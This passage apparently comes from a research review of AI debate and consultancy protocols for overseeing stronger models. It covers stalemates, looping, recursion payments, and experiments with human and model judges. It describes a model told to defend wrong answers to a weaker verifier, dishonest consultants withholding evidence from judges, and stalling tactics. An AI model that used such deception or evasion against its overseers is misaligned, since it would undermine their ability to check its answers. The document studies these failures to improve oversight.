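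Asking the same model several times worked about as well. When Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times, it gave the same answer every time on 72% of them, and 91.5% of those answers were right. A stricter version of Haiku, told to challenge by default, accepted 65% of Sonnet's answers unchanged, and 89.9% of those were right. It did not accept 35 of Sonnet's unanimous answers, but 27 of them were right. The two methods catch different errors, and answers that passed both were right 96.3% of the time.

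#### Deliberately wrong defences

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku, which didn't know this, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance.

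In the ordinary GPQA runs, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, or about 15%. The sample is small, but honest mistakes may well be harder to catch because they tend to occur on questions that are also difficult for the verifier, whereas the deliberate errors covered every question, including easy ones. The low rates for deliberate deception are therefore only mildly reassuring, and testing two sets of instructions can't establish a limit for every strategy a model might use.

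### Detection chances for open-ended questions

One GPQA question asks how to design a kit for detecting a retrovirus, a virus whose genes are made of RNA. Sonnet chose the option that involved copying the RNA into DNA before sequencing, and claimed this step was necessary. Haiku objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet replied that copying it first was the standard, validated method, and Haiku accepted the answer, which was correct.

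Haiku's question was a good one and led Sonnet to withdraw an overstatement. But nobody consulted a record, and nobody knows how often such a question would expose a wrong answer. Under the protocol, the exchange was a clarification and should have been given no weight.

One could try to measure the detection chance from past cases. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold as Zhang and colleagues, but takes its evidence from an automated verifier's scores. *E-valuator* (2025) uses such scores to monitor an AI agent while limiting false alarms on runs that would have succeeded. Both methods depend on how well the calibration data match later cases. In the simulations, Haiku accepted about 15% of Sonnet's wrong answers on GPQA and 32% on HLE, so using the GPQA figure for HLE would have underestimated the risk by about half.

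Another approach is to break an open-ended answer into sub-claims and draw one at random to check. The tenant's answer has three: the end date, the notice period and the subtraction. If a wrong deadline always made at least one of these false, each check would have at least a one-in-three chance of exposing the mistake. But all three could be true while clause 15 overrides clause 14. In that case the deadline would be wrong, but every check would pass, however many were run.

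She could add a fourth sub-claim, that nothing else in the lease changes the notice period. The list would then cover clause 15, but she would have to read and understand the whole lease to check the new item. Even that wouldn't be enough if the landlord had changed the terms in a separate letter. This is the question of relevance again. A detection chance requires agreement that the list includes every way the answer could be wrong, and nobody can usually guarantee that for open-ended questions.

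Even with a complete list, people may judge the items badly. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A model could also give accurate answers in a form that people are more likely to misjudge, so a person's average success rate doesn't establish *c* either.

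The tenant can still use the protocol to test a narrower claim, such as that every date and clause number the model cites matches the lease. That claim has a finite list of requirements, and the tenant can compare each one with a fixed record. Passing enough checks would justify accepting that the citations are accurate, but not that 30 September is the last day to give notice.

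## Stalemate and who wins by default

A debate reaches a stalemate when the judge can't tell who is right and the debaters can still make moves, but none will change the judge's mind. In the 2018 debate game, a debater who can't change the judge's mind should resign, but a debater who might win by default has no reason to do so.

Stalemates arise in several ways:

- One side avoids answering. The tenant asks whether clause 14 covers tenants, and the model replies that this depends on what "covers" means.
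- One side repeats itself. The tenant asks "Why?" after every reply, or the model gives the same reply to every question.
- The argument is too large for either side to check, like Alice's claims about RSA-2048.
- The two positions look equally strong. In honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out in 2020, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was roughly 100% against 96%. Few judges could say which figure was closer to the truth.

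Rules can force a debater to answer or make repetition expensive. They help much less when nobody can find the flaw.

Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in a debate. If the judge's opinion still changes a lot with every new statement at the end, the debate isn't converging. An opinion that stays near 50% whatever the debaters add would indicate a stalemate.

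### Dodging questions in free text

In Barnes and colleagues' early format, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. In the exchange about the unevenly frozen ice, the dishonest debater's reply left the honest one with two questions to deal with and still no answer.

Judges struggled to track which questions were still open. Debaters often restated their most persuasive points instead of narrowing the disagreement.

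The dishonest debater could also break the problem down misleadingly using claims that were individually true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own. This suggests a risk for any protocol in which the challenger only asks questions, since a judge may prefer a wrong explanation to well-founded doubts.

### The structured rounds of 2019

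Barnes and colleagues responded with rules that give both debaters the same tasks at the same time. Each round starts with a claim that one debater defends and an objection that the other defends. It then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims.
2. Both object to the other's argument. They can dispute particular claims or the way the claims fit together.
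3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. If the debaters have conceded every objection, or the debate has reached its depth limit (the maximum number of rounds), the judge decides. The team calls this arbitration.

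The judge focuses on the last round and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

In the team's example, Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and Bob objects that there are eight. Two rounds later, the dispute has narrowed to the range between 5 and 10, where Alice counts two primes and Bob counts one. No objection remains, so the judge decides that last question, which settles the debate. Bob gives the correct count each time, although the rules would let him object without one.

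A debater can no longer ignore an objection, because conceding it changes the argument and challenging it may decide the debate. But a set of true claims can still mislead, and an opponent who has to pick one claim can't attack the overall impression. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a standing question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything both debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round.

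They also stopped asking whether claims were true, since it can be unclear what counts as true. Instead, debaters answered subquestions and could propose better answers than their opponent's. This makes the dispute clearer, but it pushes the challenger towards making a rival claim instead of objecting.

### Looping and recursion payments

Someone has to choose which part of the argument the next round covers. If a random draw decides which debater chooses, a dishonest debater can use every turn to return to the same question, which Barnes and Christiano call looping.

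Suppose the judge can decide only a claim ten levels down, and Alice takes the debate back to the top whenever she wins the draw to choose. Bob then needs to win ten draws in a row, which takes 2,046 rounds on average. A depth limit would end the debate sooner, but probably on a claim the judge can't assess.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is the recursion payment, a small part of a debater's score that buys the right to choose. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay:

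- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If one is willing, that debater chooses where to go next.
- If both are willing, a random draw selects one of them.

If the payment is 0.1 points per loop and Alice expects to lose 5 points when the judge decides, she gives up as many points over 50 loops as she would by losing. The payments also let the debate end naturally when neither debater will pay, because neither then expects another round to improve their score by more than the payment.

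The number of points deducted for another round has to be low enough that honest challengers will still ask for one. If Bob has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an error worth 5 points, another round is worth only 0.005 points to him. He won't give up 0.1 points for it, so the debate ends with the error still hidden. Deducting points therefore discourages idle repetition but doesn't help a challenger facing an obfuscated argument.

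Another way to stop repetition is to make the challenger's commitments stricter. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong, and that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. If Bob defends the lemma by citing earlier results, she can't reject those one after another, because she has already accepted everything before page 1729. This works well against endless objections, but only if the challenger can find the first mistake.

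### Forcing a draw

A judge who has to choose between two answers can't declare a draw. If the judge guesses, a dishonest debater who would otherwise lose can win half the time by forcing a stalemate. Even if judges decided every other debate correctly, stalemates in one debate out of five would reduce their accuracy to 90%, and Barnes and colleagues had set a target of more than 90%.

Barnes and colleagues feared that cross-examination might create new ways to delay or confuse a debate, but they didn't describe a specific tactic. Besides endless backtracking and trick questions, one possible tactic under their rules is to keep asking questions about previous answers, since a debater can question a copy about an earlier cross-examination answer as well as about the original argument.

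The team planned to look for such strategies and change the rules to remove them. The depth limit and the short space for quotations restrict delay, but confusion is harder to prevent. A judge who sees two debaters accuse each other of evasion may be no better able to decide between them than one who reads free text.

### What silence tells the judge

When a structured debate ends before the depth limit, the judge has to interpret what the debaters conceded and what they never disputed. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that any objection a debater conceded was one the judge would probably have accepted, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection the judge would probably have accepted. The team was fairly sure these instructions were wrong.

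In their example, a dishonest debater, Alice, currently has a 10% chance of winning. If her opponent, Bob, challenges one of her objections, that dispute may decide the whole debate. So she gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success.

Suppose Bob's opponent raises an objection that has a 15% chance of succeeding if he challenges it. Bob's chance of winning falls from 90% to 85% if he challenges the objection, but only to 88% if he concedes it, so he should concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, when it would have failed 85% of the time.

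But if the judge does assume this, conceding may leave Bob with only a 60% chance, so he should challenge after all. The meaning of a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how they expect the judge to interpret it. Barnes and colleagues had no solution to this circularity.

Objections that nobody raised are just as hard to interpret. Alice has little to lose, so if she stays silent, she probably doesn't know of an objection with even a modest chance of success. Bob is winning and should be more careful, because raising an objection with an 80% chance of success could reduce his chance of winning from 90% to 80%. He may therefore keep quiet about a serious flaw.

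Silence from the losing side is therefore better evidence than silence from the winning side, but the judge can't make full use of this without knowing which side is losing. A debater may also leave out a good objection because the rules limit all of its objections to a combined 250 characters.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

A judge who is told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest can break some stalemates by finding evidence that one of them lied, which can be much easier than weighing two arguments that look equally strong.

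The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that the best strategy doesn't depend on it. If an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy regardless of how the judge decides when both debaters lie.

It does matter during training, because debaters who both lie may gain little by lying slightly less. Concessions are also risky, because two copies of one model are likely to share some mistakes. Bob may concede a false claim because he believes it too, and the judge then accepts it even though the debaters' agreement is weak evidence. The assumption therefore suits analysing ideal play better than checking a single answer.

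### Comparing the defaults

If a stalemate can't be avoided, the rules have to say who wins. The protocols described so far do this in different ways.

| Default outcome | Where it applies | Error it favours | Who gains by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw | Human debates of 2019 | Accepting a false claim | A debater whose false argument is too long to check |
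| The judge rejects the claim when the rounds run out | Review of one model by one person | Rejecting a true claim | Anyone who wants the claim to fail |
| The prover wins if the opponent never aborts | Debate about a written computation with uncertain judgments | Accepting a false claim whose error the opponent missed | Nobody can prolong the debate, but the prover gains if the opponent holds back |
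| The prover loses if the decomposition is too sensitive to small errors | Prover-estimator debate and random checks of sub-claims | Rejecting a true claim that has only fragile arguments | Nobody can prolong the debate, but the challenger gains if neither side can locate a flaw |

The review designed by Zhang and colleagues ends in rejection if the rounds run out, so a model can't save a false claim by stalling. A message over the length limit also ends the review in rejection, so the model can't overwhelm the person with text. An ordinary user has no reason to waste rounds, but doing so would be a good strategy for an opponent who took the user's place and earned a reward for every rejection.

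During training, human raters deter Bob from aborting without good reason. In the arrangement that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe for deployment, no human checks his objection, so it is effectively a veto. Whether he uses it sensibly depends on how well his training carries over.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes rejecting unstable arguments as erring on the side of safety. It presents this as unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

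Whether it is safe to reject an answer depends on what happens next. If a judge rejects a change to some software, the old version stays in use. If the tenant rejects the answer "30 September", she can ask a solicitor. But if the tub must either overflow or not, rejecting one answer means accepting the other, and neither is a cautious default.

#### Leaving the question open

The rules could also let a judge conclude that the debate can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues propose a way to test such a claim. In their example, the debate is limited to 100 moves, and Alice says that the game being debated will take longer than that to resolve. She then plays it against Bob, trying to hold out while he tries to win quickly. Her claim is justified unless Bob wins within 100 moves.

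Delay is evidence here because Alice has said in advance that she can hold out, and Bob has every chance to stop her. In the vacation debate, she could similarly argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To answer her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

This outcome also has a drawback. The organisers would notice if debaters learned to claim ignorance about everything, but they might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice should have admitted ignorance but Bob couldn't prove it. Even so, an unresolved question seems better than a guess that looks like a verdict. As Irving and colleagues write, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

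### Do bare requests cause stalemates?

The regress argument is a reason to think that letting a challenger ask "Why?" without asserting anything creates stalemates. Suppose, for example, that a claim needs 15 passed checks and the review lasts at most 20 rounds. Six clarifying questions are enough to defeat a true claim, even if the model answers them all well, because only 14 rounds remain for checks. The burden of proof is on the model throughout, and only the questions change the result.

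The verifier in the simulations by Sedoc and colleagues could make this sort of challenge. It was prompted to pick the single most suspicious sub-claim, leave obviously correct ones alone and remember that "unnecessary challenges waste the fatigue budget". This is sensible advice, but the prompt set no penalty for ignoring it.

The opposing view is that requests only reveal who has the burden of proof. The tenant can ask "Why?" twenty times without defeating the model's argument if it stands until someone shows a flaw, but the same questions defeat it if the judge rejects unsettled claims. Stalemates also occur when both sides make definite claims, as they do about RSA-2048, so banning requests wouldn't prevent them. A ban would also silence people with good reasons for doubt and deprive honest debaters of a way to expose vagueness.

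Prover-estimator debate supports this second view. In the paper's code review example, Bob can't identify a bug but can estimate where bugs are likely. A low probability works much like a request for more tests, and Alice must provide enough to make her claim convincing, even if no single test is conclusive. Bob's doubts don't stall the debate, because the number of rounds is fixed and he loses points if his probabilities are wrong in a way Alice can identify.

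The second view seems closer to the truth for deciding who wins, but it underestimates how much of a limited budget the questioner can use up when asking carries no penalty. A designer who puts the burden of proof on the model should therefore penalize requests or reserve enough rounds for the most important checks, because otherwise the model might lose only because the questioner kept asking.

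## Experiments in which the judge asks questions

In three studies from 2023 and 2024, judges faced problems they couldn't reliably solve alone and heard from a person or model that knew more. Having a second expert argue the other side usually helped. Asking questions made surprisingly little difference to the judges' accuracy.

### Measuring how well a judge decides

The simplest measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. An accuracy of 76% means little without something to compare it with. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore also measured how well a judge did with no help and how well it did with all the information the experts had. A model judge scored 48% with no help, 76% after a debate and 92.5% with all the information. Debate therefore closed a little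 over 60% of the gap:

(76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) ≈ 0.63.

A judge is well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they get nine in ten answers right when they are 90% sure of each. Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping verdicts by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. If judges are well calibrated, an organiser can use their confidence to set aside doubtful verdicts. In one version of debate, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they got 94% of those right.

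Judges' time also matters. Michael and colleagues combined accuracy, confidence and length in one score,

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and leaves at once scores −1. One who continues three times and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.3, but one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.5.

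If developers want to train models on the verdicts, the protocol must also reward true answers more than false ones. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player beats another. They gave each of 20 debaters one rating for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers. Debaters did better with the right answer, and more persuasive debaters had a bigger advantage. Kenton and colleagues did the same with five debaters on more kinds of task. All five did better with the right answer, but more persuasive debaters didn't clearly have a bigger advantage.

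### Human experts and human judges

Michael and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts. The experts had read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, but the judge hadn't. The judge saw two possible answers and could learn about the story only from the experts' arguments and the passages they quoted. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so nobody could pass off an invented passage as real.

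Nineteen people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge could then comment or ask questions, and either continue the session or end it. In some sessions, GPT-4 played the experts.

| Experts and protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error | Average score |
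|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were more accurate and took less time in debate than in consultancy, but the evidence for the difference in accuracy isn't strong. If the protocols were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or nearly 5% after allowing for differences between judges. The mix of participants had also changed by the time the team added consultancy, several months after the debates began.

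Only human debate had an average score above −1. In the other three conditions, judges would have scored better on average by answering 50% without asking any questions. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

GPT-4 did no better in debate than in consultancy, probably because it was bad at both. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who picked the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

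### How consultants dealt with questions

Judges could ask questions in all four conditions, so these figures don't show how much the questions helped. The transcripts give a better idea, but Michael and colleagues picked the published ones to illustrate particular points, so they aren't a representative sample.

In one story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents, and the judge has to say why. The right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. A consultant defending the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States".

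The judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer. The consultant appeared to cooperate, mentioning that the Cubans were later arrested and that someone found their weapons, but left out that Pashkov had planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but the passage about the car was in between. After 11 speeches from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

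In a debate on the same question, the honest debater's opening speech quoted the Cubans' complaint that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. The judge asked whether this meant Pashkov, and later how he had framed them. The honest debater answered by quoting the passage about the invoice and the car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. The judge's questions were no cleverer than those in the consultancy, but in the debate one of the debaters was trying to lead the judge to the right answer.

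#### Questions that worked

One judge caught a dishonest consultant. The story was about "changelings", people whose bodies doctors have altered for life on other planets, and the question was about the main benefit of becoming one. The consultant wrongly argued that it was superhuman powers, and quoted a fragment about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge kept asking for the text on either side of the fragment and between the other quotations. That text included a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by working as changelings. This supported the other answer, efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, which the judge eventually chose. Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical.

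The participants met regularly to discuss what worked. They advised judges to:

- ask for longer versions of quotations
- describe how the other answer could be right and see whether the consultant can refute it
- ask for evidence against the other answer, because a consultant who is asked for evidence in its favour can say that there isn't any
- request passages from parts of the story that the consultant hasn't mentioned, even at random.

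Dishonest consultants got advice too. They could deny that any contrary evidence existed, or seem helpful if the judge was getting suspicious.

Requesting passages at random resembles the evidence checks of Zhang and colleagues, because the consultant doesn't choose what the judge sees. But 500 characters is less than 2% of an average story, so if one short passage decides the question, a judge who requests text at random has only about a 2% chance of finding it in each round. Targeted questions are usually better, although the judge has to guess what is missing to ask them.

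Judges often reached the wrong verdict. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence, which was the most common cause. In a quarter of these wrongly decided debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other.

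### Debate with and without the judge's questions

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of questions more directly. They also used QuALITY stories, but all the experts were models. In the main experiment with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive one. Each exchange lasted three rounds, in which the experts wrote at most 900 words in total.

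In static debate, the judge read the finished transcript and gave a verdict, while in interactive debate the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions, giving 953 verdicts across debate and consultancy. They were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. Other judgments, made without an expert's help, were right 60% of the time.

Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because judges who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

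In the static version of their consultancy experiment, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and a person then read the transcript and decided. Because both versions included questions, the comparison shows only whether it matters that the person who decides also asks them, not the effect of questioning itself. They found no significant difference.

The following table separates the effect of the questions from the effect of having an opponent.

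| Study and judges | What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | The judge could ask questions in a debate | None |
| Khan and colleagues, models | A model asked questions in a debate | Lower with every judge model |
| Khan and colleagues, people | A person instead of a model questioned the consultant | No significant difference |
| Khan and colleagues, models | More rounds of consultancy, up to six | Higher |
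| Kenton and colleagues, models | One round of consultancy instead of three | No significant difference |
| Khan and colleagues, people | An opponent, with the judge asking questions in both protocols | Higher |
| Michael and colleagues, people | An opponent, with human experts and the judge asking questions in both protocols | Higher |

The results across rounds of consultancy are the best sign that questions help when there is no opponent. Khan and colleagues suggest that a model judge defers less to a consultant as the questioning goes on. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive in later rounds. But extra rounds also bring more quotations, which could explain the improvement. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut consultancy to a single round, which leaves little room for questions and replies.

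#### Why questions made so little difference

The experiment with human judges collected roughly 240 verdicts for each version of debate and consultancy, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of five percentage points. Judges also had only two chances to comment in each debate.

The task may not have needed questions from the judge either. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the opening arguments may be enough to answer QuALITY questions, which would leave little for rebuttals to add. Questions from the judge would then add little too.

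The judges also depended more on quotations than on what the experts said about them. In a test with model judges, accuracy was highest when the experts could only quote and lowest when they could only argue. Of the 16 human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. A judge's question helps in this setting if it brings out a useful passage, and in a debate the opponent is already looking for one. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In only 5% had a debater failed to address a question from the judge.

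By contrast, early trials by Michael and colleagues are some evidence that clarifying questions help when debaters can't tell what the judge has misunderstood. At first, the judge couldn't interact and the debaters decided together when to stop. Judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody cleared up, and honest debaters stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been. The team then let the judge ask questions, but it changed who ended the debate at the same time and gave no accuracy figures.

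#### The effect of an opponent

The evidence that an opponent helps is much stronger. Khan and colleagues found that judges erred in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

When a judge in consultancy asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and gets nothing useful, the consultant may be honest and have none to show, or dishonest and hiding it. The replies can look the same in both cases, and better questions may not help the judge tell them apart. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can produce any such evidence, so if none appears, the judge has some reason to think none exists.

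As Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, so more persuasive experts widened the gap between the protocols. This changes how to read the earlier result from Michael and colleagues, who found no difference between the protocols with GPT-4 as the expert. Khan and colleagues, using GPT-4-Turbo and selecting persuasive arguments, did find one, in the same direction as for skilled human debaters.

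In all these experiments, judges had a reliable way to check quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without one, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

### Tasks without a hidden text

In experiments using QuALITY, the judge can reason as well as the experts but is at a disadvantage because they haven't read the story. A person overseeing a stronger model may instead have all the information but be unable to follow the reasoning.

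Kenton and colleagues tested both situations on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the experts could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, judges and experts had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

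Debate generally outperformed consultancy, even though judges could question only the consultant. The team left questions out of the debates because of Khan and colleagues' result.

When Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the judge answering alone, debate did less well:

| Task | Accuracy after a debate, compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden text | Higher for every judge except Gemma 7B |
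| Text-only questions with nothing hidden | Higher for GPT-3.5, no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, lower for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Questions with images | No significant difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge tested |

A judge benefits from a debate when the debaters can provide facts the judge lacks. There is much less evidence that debate makes up for a judge's weaker reasoning. One explanation is that the judge may not recognise a good objection. The team read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

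Another 12 debates used questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Half the errors in these debates arose because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a convenient interpretation. A clarifying question or cross-examination of saved copies might have helped. None of these three studies tried cross-examining saved copies, which Kenton and colleagues list as future work.

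### Whether consultancy is a fair baseline

The main objection to consultancy as a baseline is that the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, which may make questioning a single model look worse than it is. The proportion of wrong answers can change which protocol looks better. Suppose judges in consultancy accept 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, while judges in debate accept 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The table shows how accurate both groups of judges would be with two different experts.

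| Protocol | Accuracy if the expert's answer is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the expert's answer is right 84% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 57.5% | 83% |
| Debate | 67.5% | 79% |

The judges and protocols are the same in both columns. With these figures, consultancy outperforms debate when the expert is right more than 75% of the time.

The results for open roles are similar. Kenton and colleagues selected the transcripts in which the expert was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. This answer was right on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of the other text-only questions and 71% of questions with images. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on questions about a hidden text. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while weaker judges were again more accurate in consultancy. But when the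 expert's answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often in debate.

Michael and colleagues chose assigned roles because they imitate the worst case in training. Khan and colleagues' results give this reasoning some support. When they selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, dishonest consultants improved more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Training a single model to win approval could plausibly have the same effect.

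The objection is right about accuracy, which depends heavily on how often the expert is wrong. A consultancy experiment with an even split of right and wrong answers can't show how well an ordinary user does by questioning an ordinary model. It does show how often judges accept false answers, which matters more for training because training rewards the model for every false answer a judge accepts. Judges accepted false answers less often in debate than in consultancy, with both assigned and open roles. Researchers could avoid much of the dispute by separately reporting how often judges accept right and wrong answers.

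The open-role results don't show what a model would do if it could choose its lies. Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts from the assigned roles, so no expert in them chose a side. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, which Kenton and colleagues suspect fell on harder questions than average. A scheming model would lie where it expected the judge to believe it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

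In 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge started between 45% and 55% confident in each answer, because the questions were about obscure stories whose plots the judge couldn't guess. They didn't test whether their results hold for judges with strong views or with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks.

Confirmation bias could do more harm when the judge chooses the questions. Suppose the tenant believes she can give notice until 31 October. She might ask the model only whether clause 14 could apply just to landlords, and not whether another clause requires even longer notice. An opponent could raise clause 15 even if she didn't ask. Without an opponent, drawing checks at random from a fixed list would also leave less of the choice to her, but few open-ended questions have such a list.

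## Experiments with critics who are free to agree

In most earlier experiments, including the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, the second model had to oppose the first. A critic that must always object will object to right answers as well as wrong ones, so the judge learns nothing from the objection itself and has to rely on the arguments. If the critic may agree, an objection is evidence that the answer may be wrong. Two experiments from 2026 gave the critic this freedom. Both also changed other things, so they can't isolate the effect of this rule, but they show when such a critic helps and how it fails.

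### A critic that may agree or disagree

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to each. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the critic's only advantage over it was skill. The researchers checked the judge's decisions against tests for the programs and correct grids for the puzzles, which the models couldn't see.

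The critic couldn't change its position later, but the game wasn't zero-sum, because the critic did well by agreeing with a correct solution or rejecting a wrong one.

Judges saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence (open consultancy), the solution with the critic's opening statement, or a full debate with two rounds of speeches from both models. The table shows how often they were right in each condition.

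| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Proposer's defence | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% |
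| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three judges, by 14 to 16 percentage points in macro-F1, and made no significant difference for the other two. Macro-F1, the main score Elasky and colleagues used, averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

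Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted a solution in 18.3% of cases after hearing only the proposer's defence, and in 8.3% after a debate. The proposer's defence evidently makes any solution easier to believe, whether right or wrong. On the puzzles, judges who heard it were much less likely to reject right solutions than when they saw the solution alone, but more likely to accept wrong ones. For Opus 4.5, wrong rejections fell from 21.0% of cases to 2.5%, while wrong acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

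Extra text alone doesn't explain the critic's effect. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave judges a second proposer that independently wrote and defended a solution. This made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

#### The shortened exchange

The critic's opening statement alone worked as well as a full debate. For the three judges that benefited, the short and full versions led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. The short version was also cheaper, at about $0.13 per puzzle with the Gemini models, compared with $0.49 for a full debate.

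Kenton and colleagues had suspected the same of questions about hidden stories. Elasky and colleagues also let the judge ask questions between rounds and, like Khan and colleagues, found no significant effect on accuracy. But all these debaters were untrained, and debaters trained to win might make better use of rebuttals.

#### Why only some judges benefited

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. Neither condition held for the two judges that didn't benefit. Their critics were about as good at the task as they were, and they did less of their own checking once a critic had spoken. In a sample of transcripts labeled by a model, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. No human checked these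 labels, though the difference is large.

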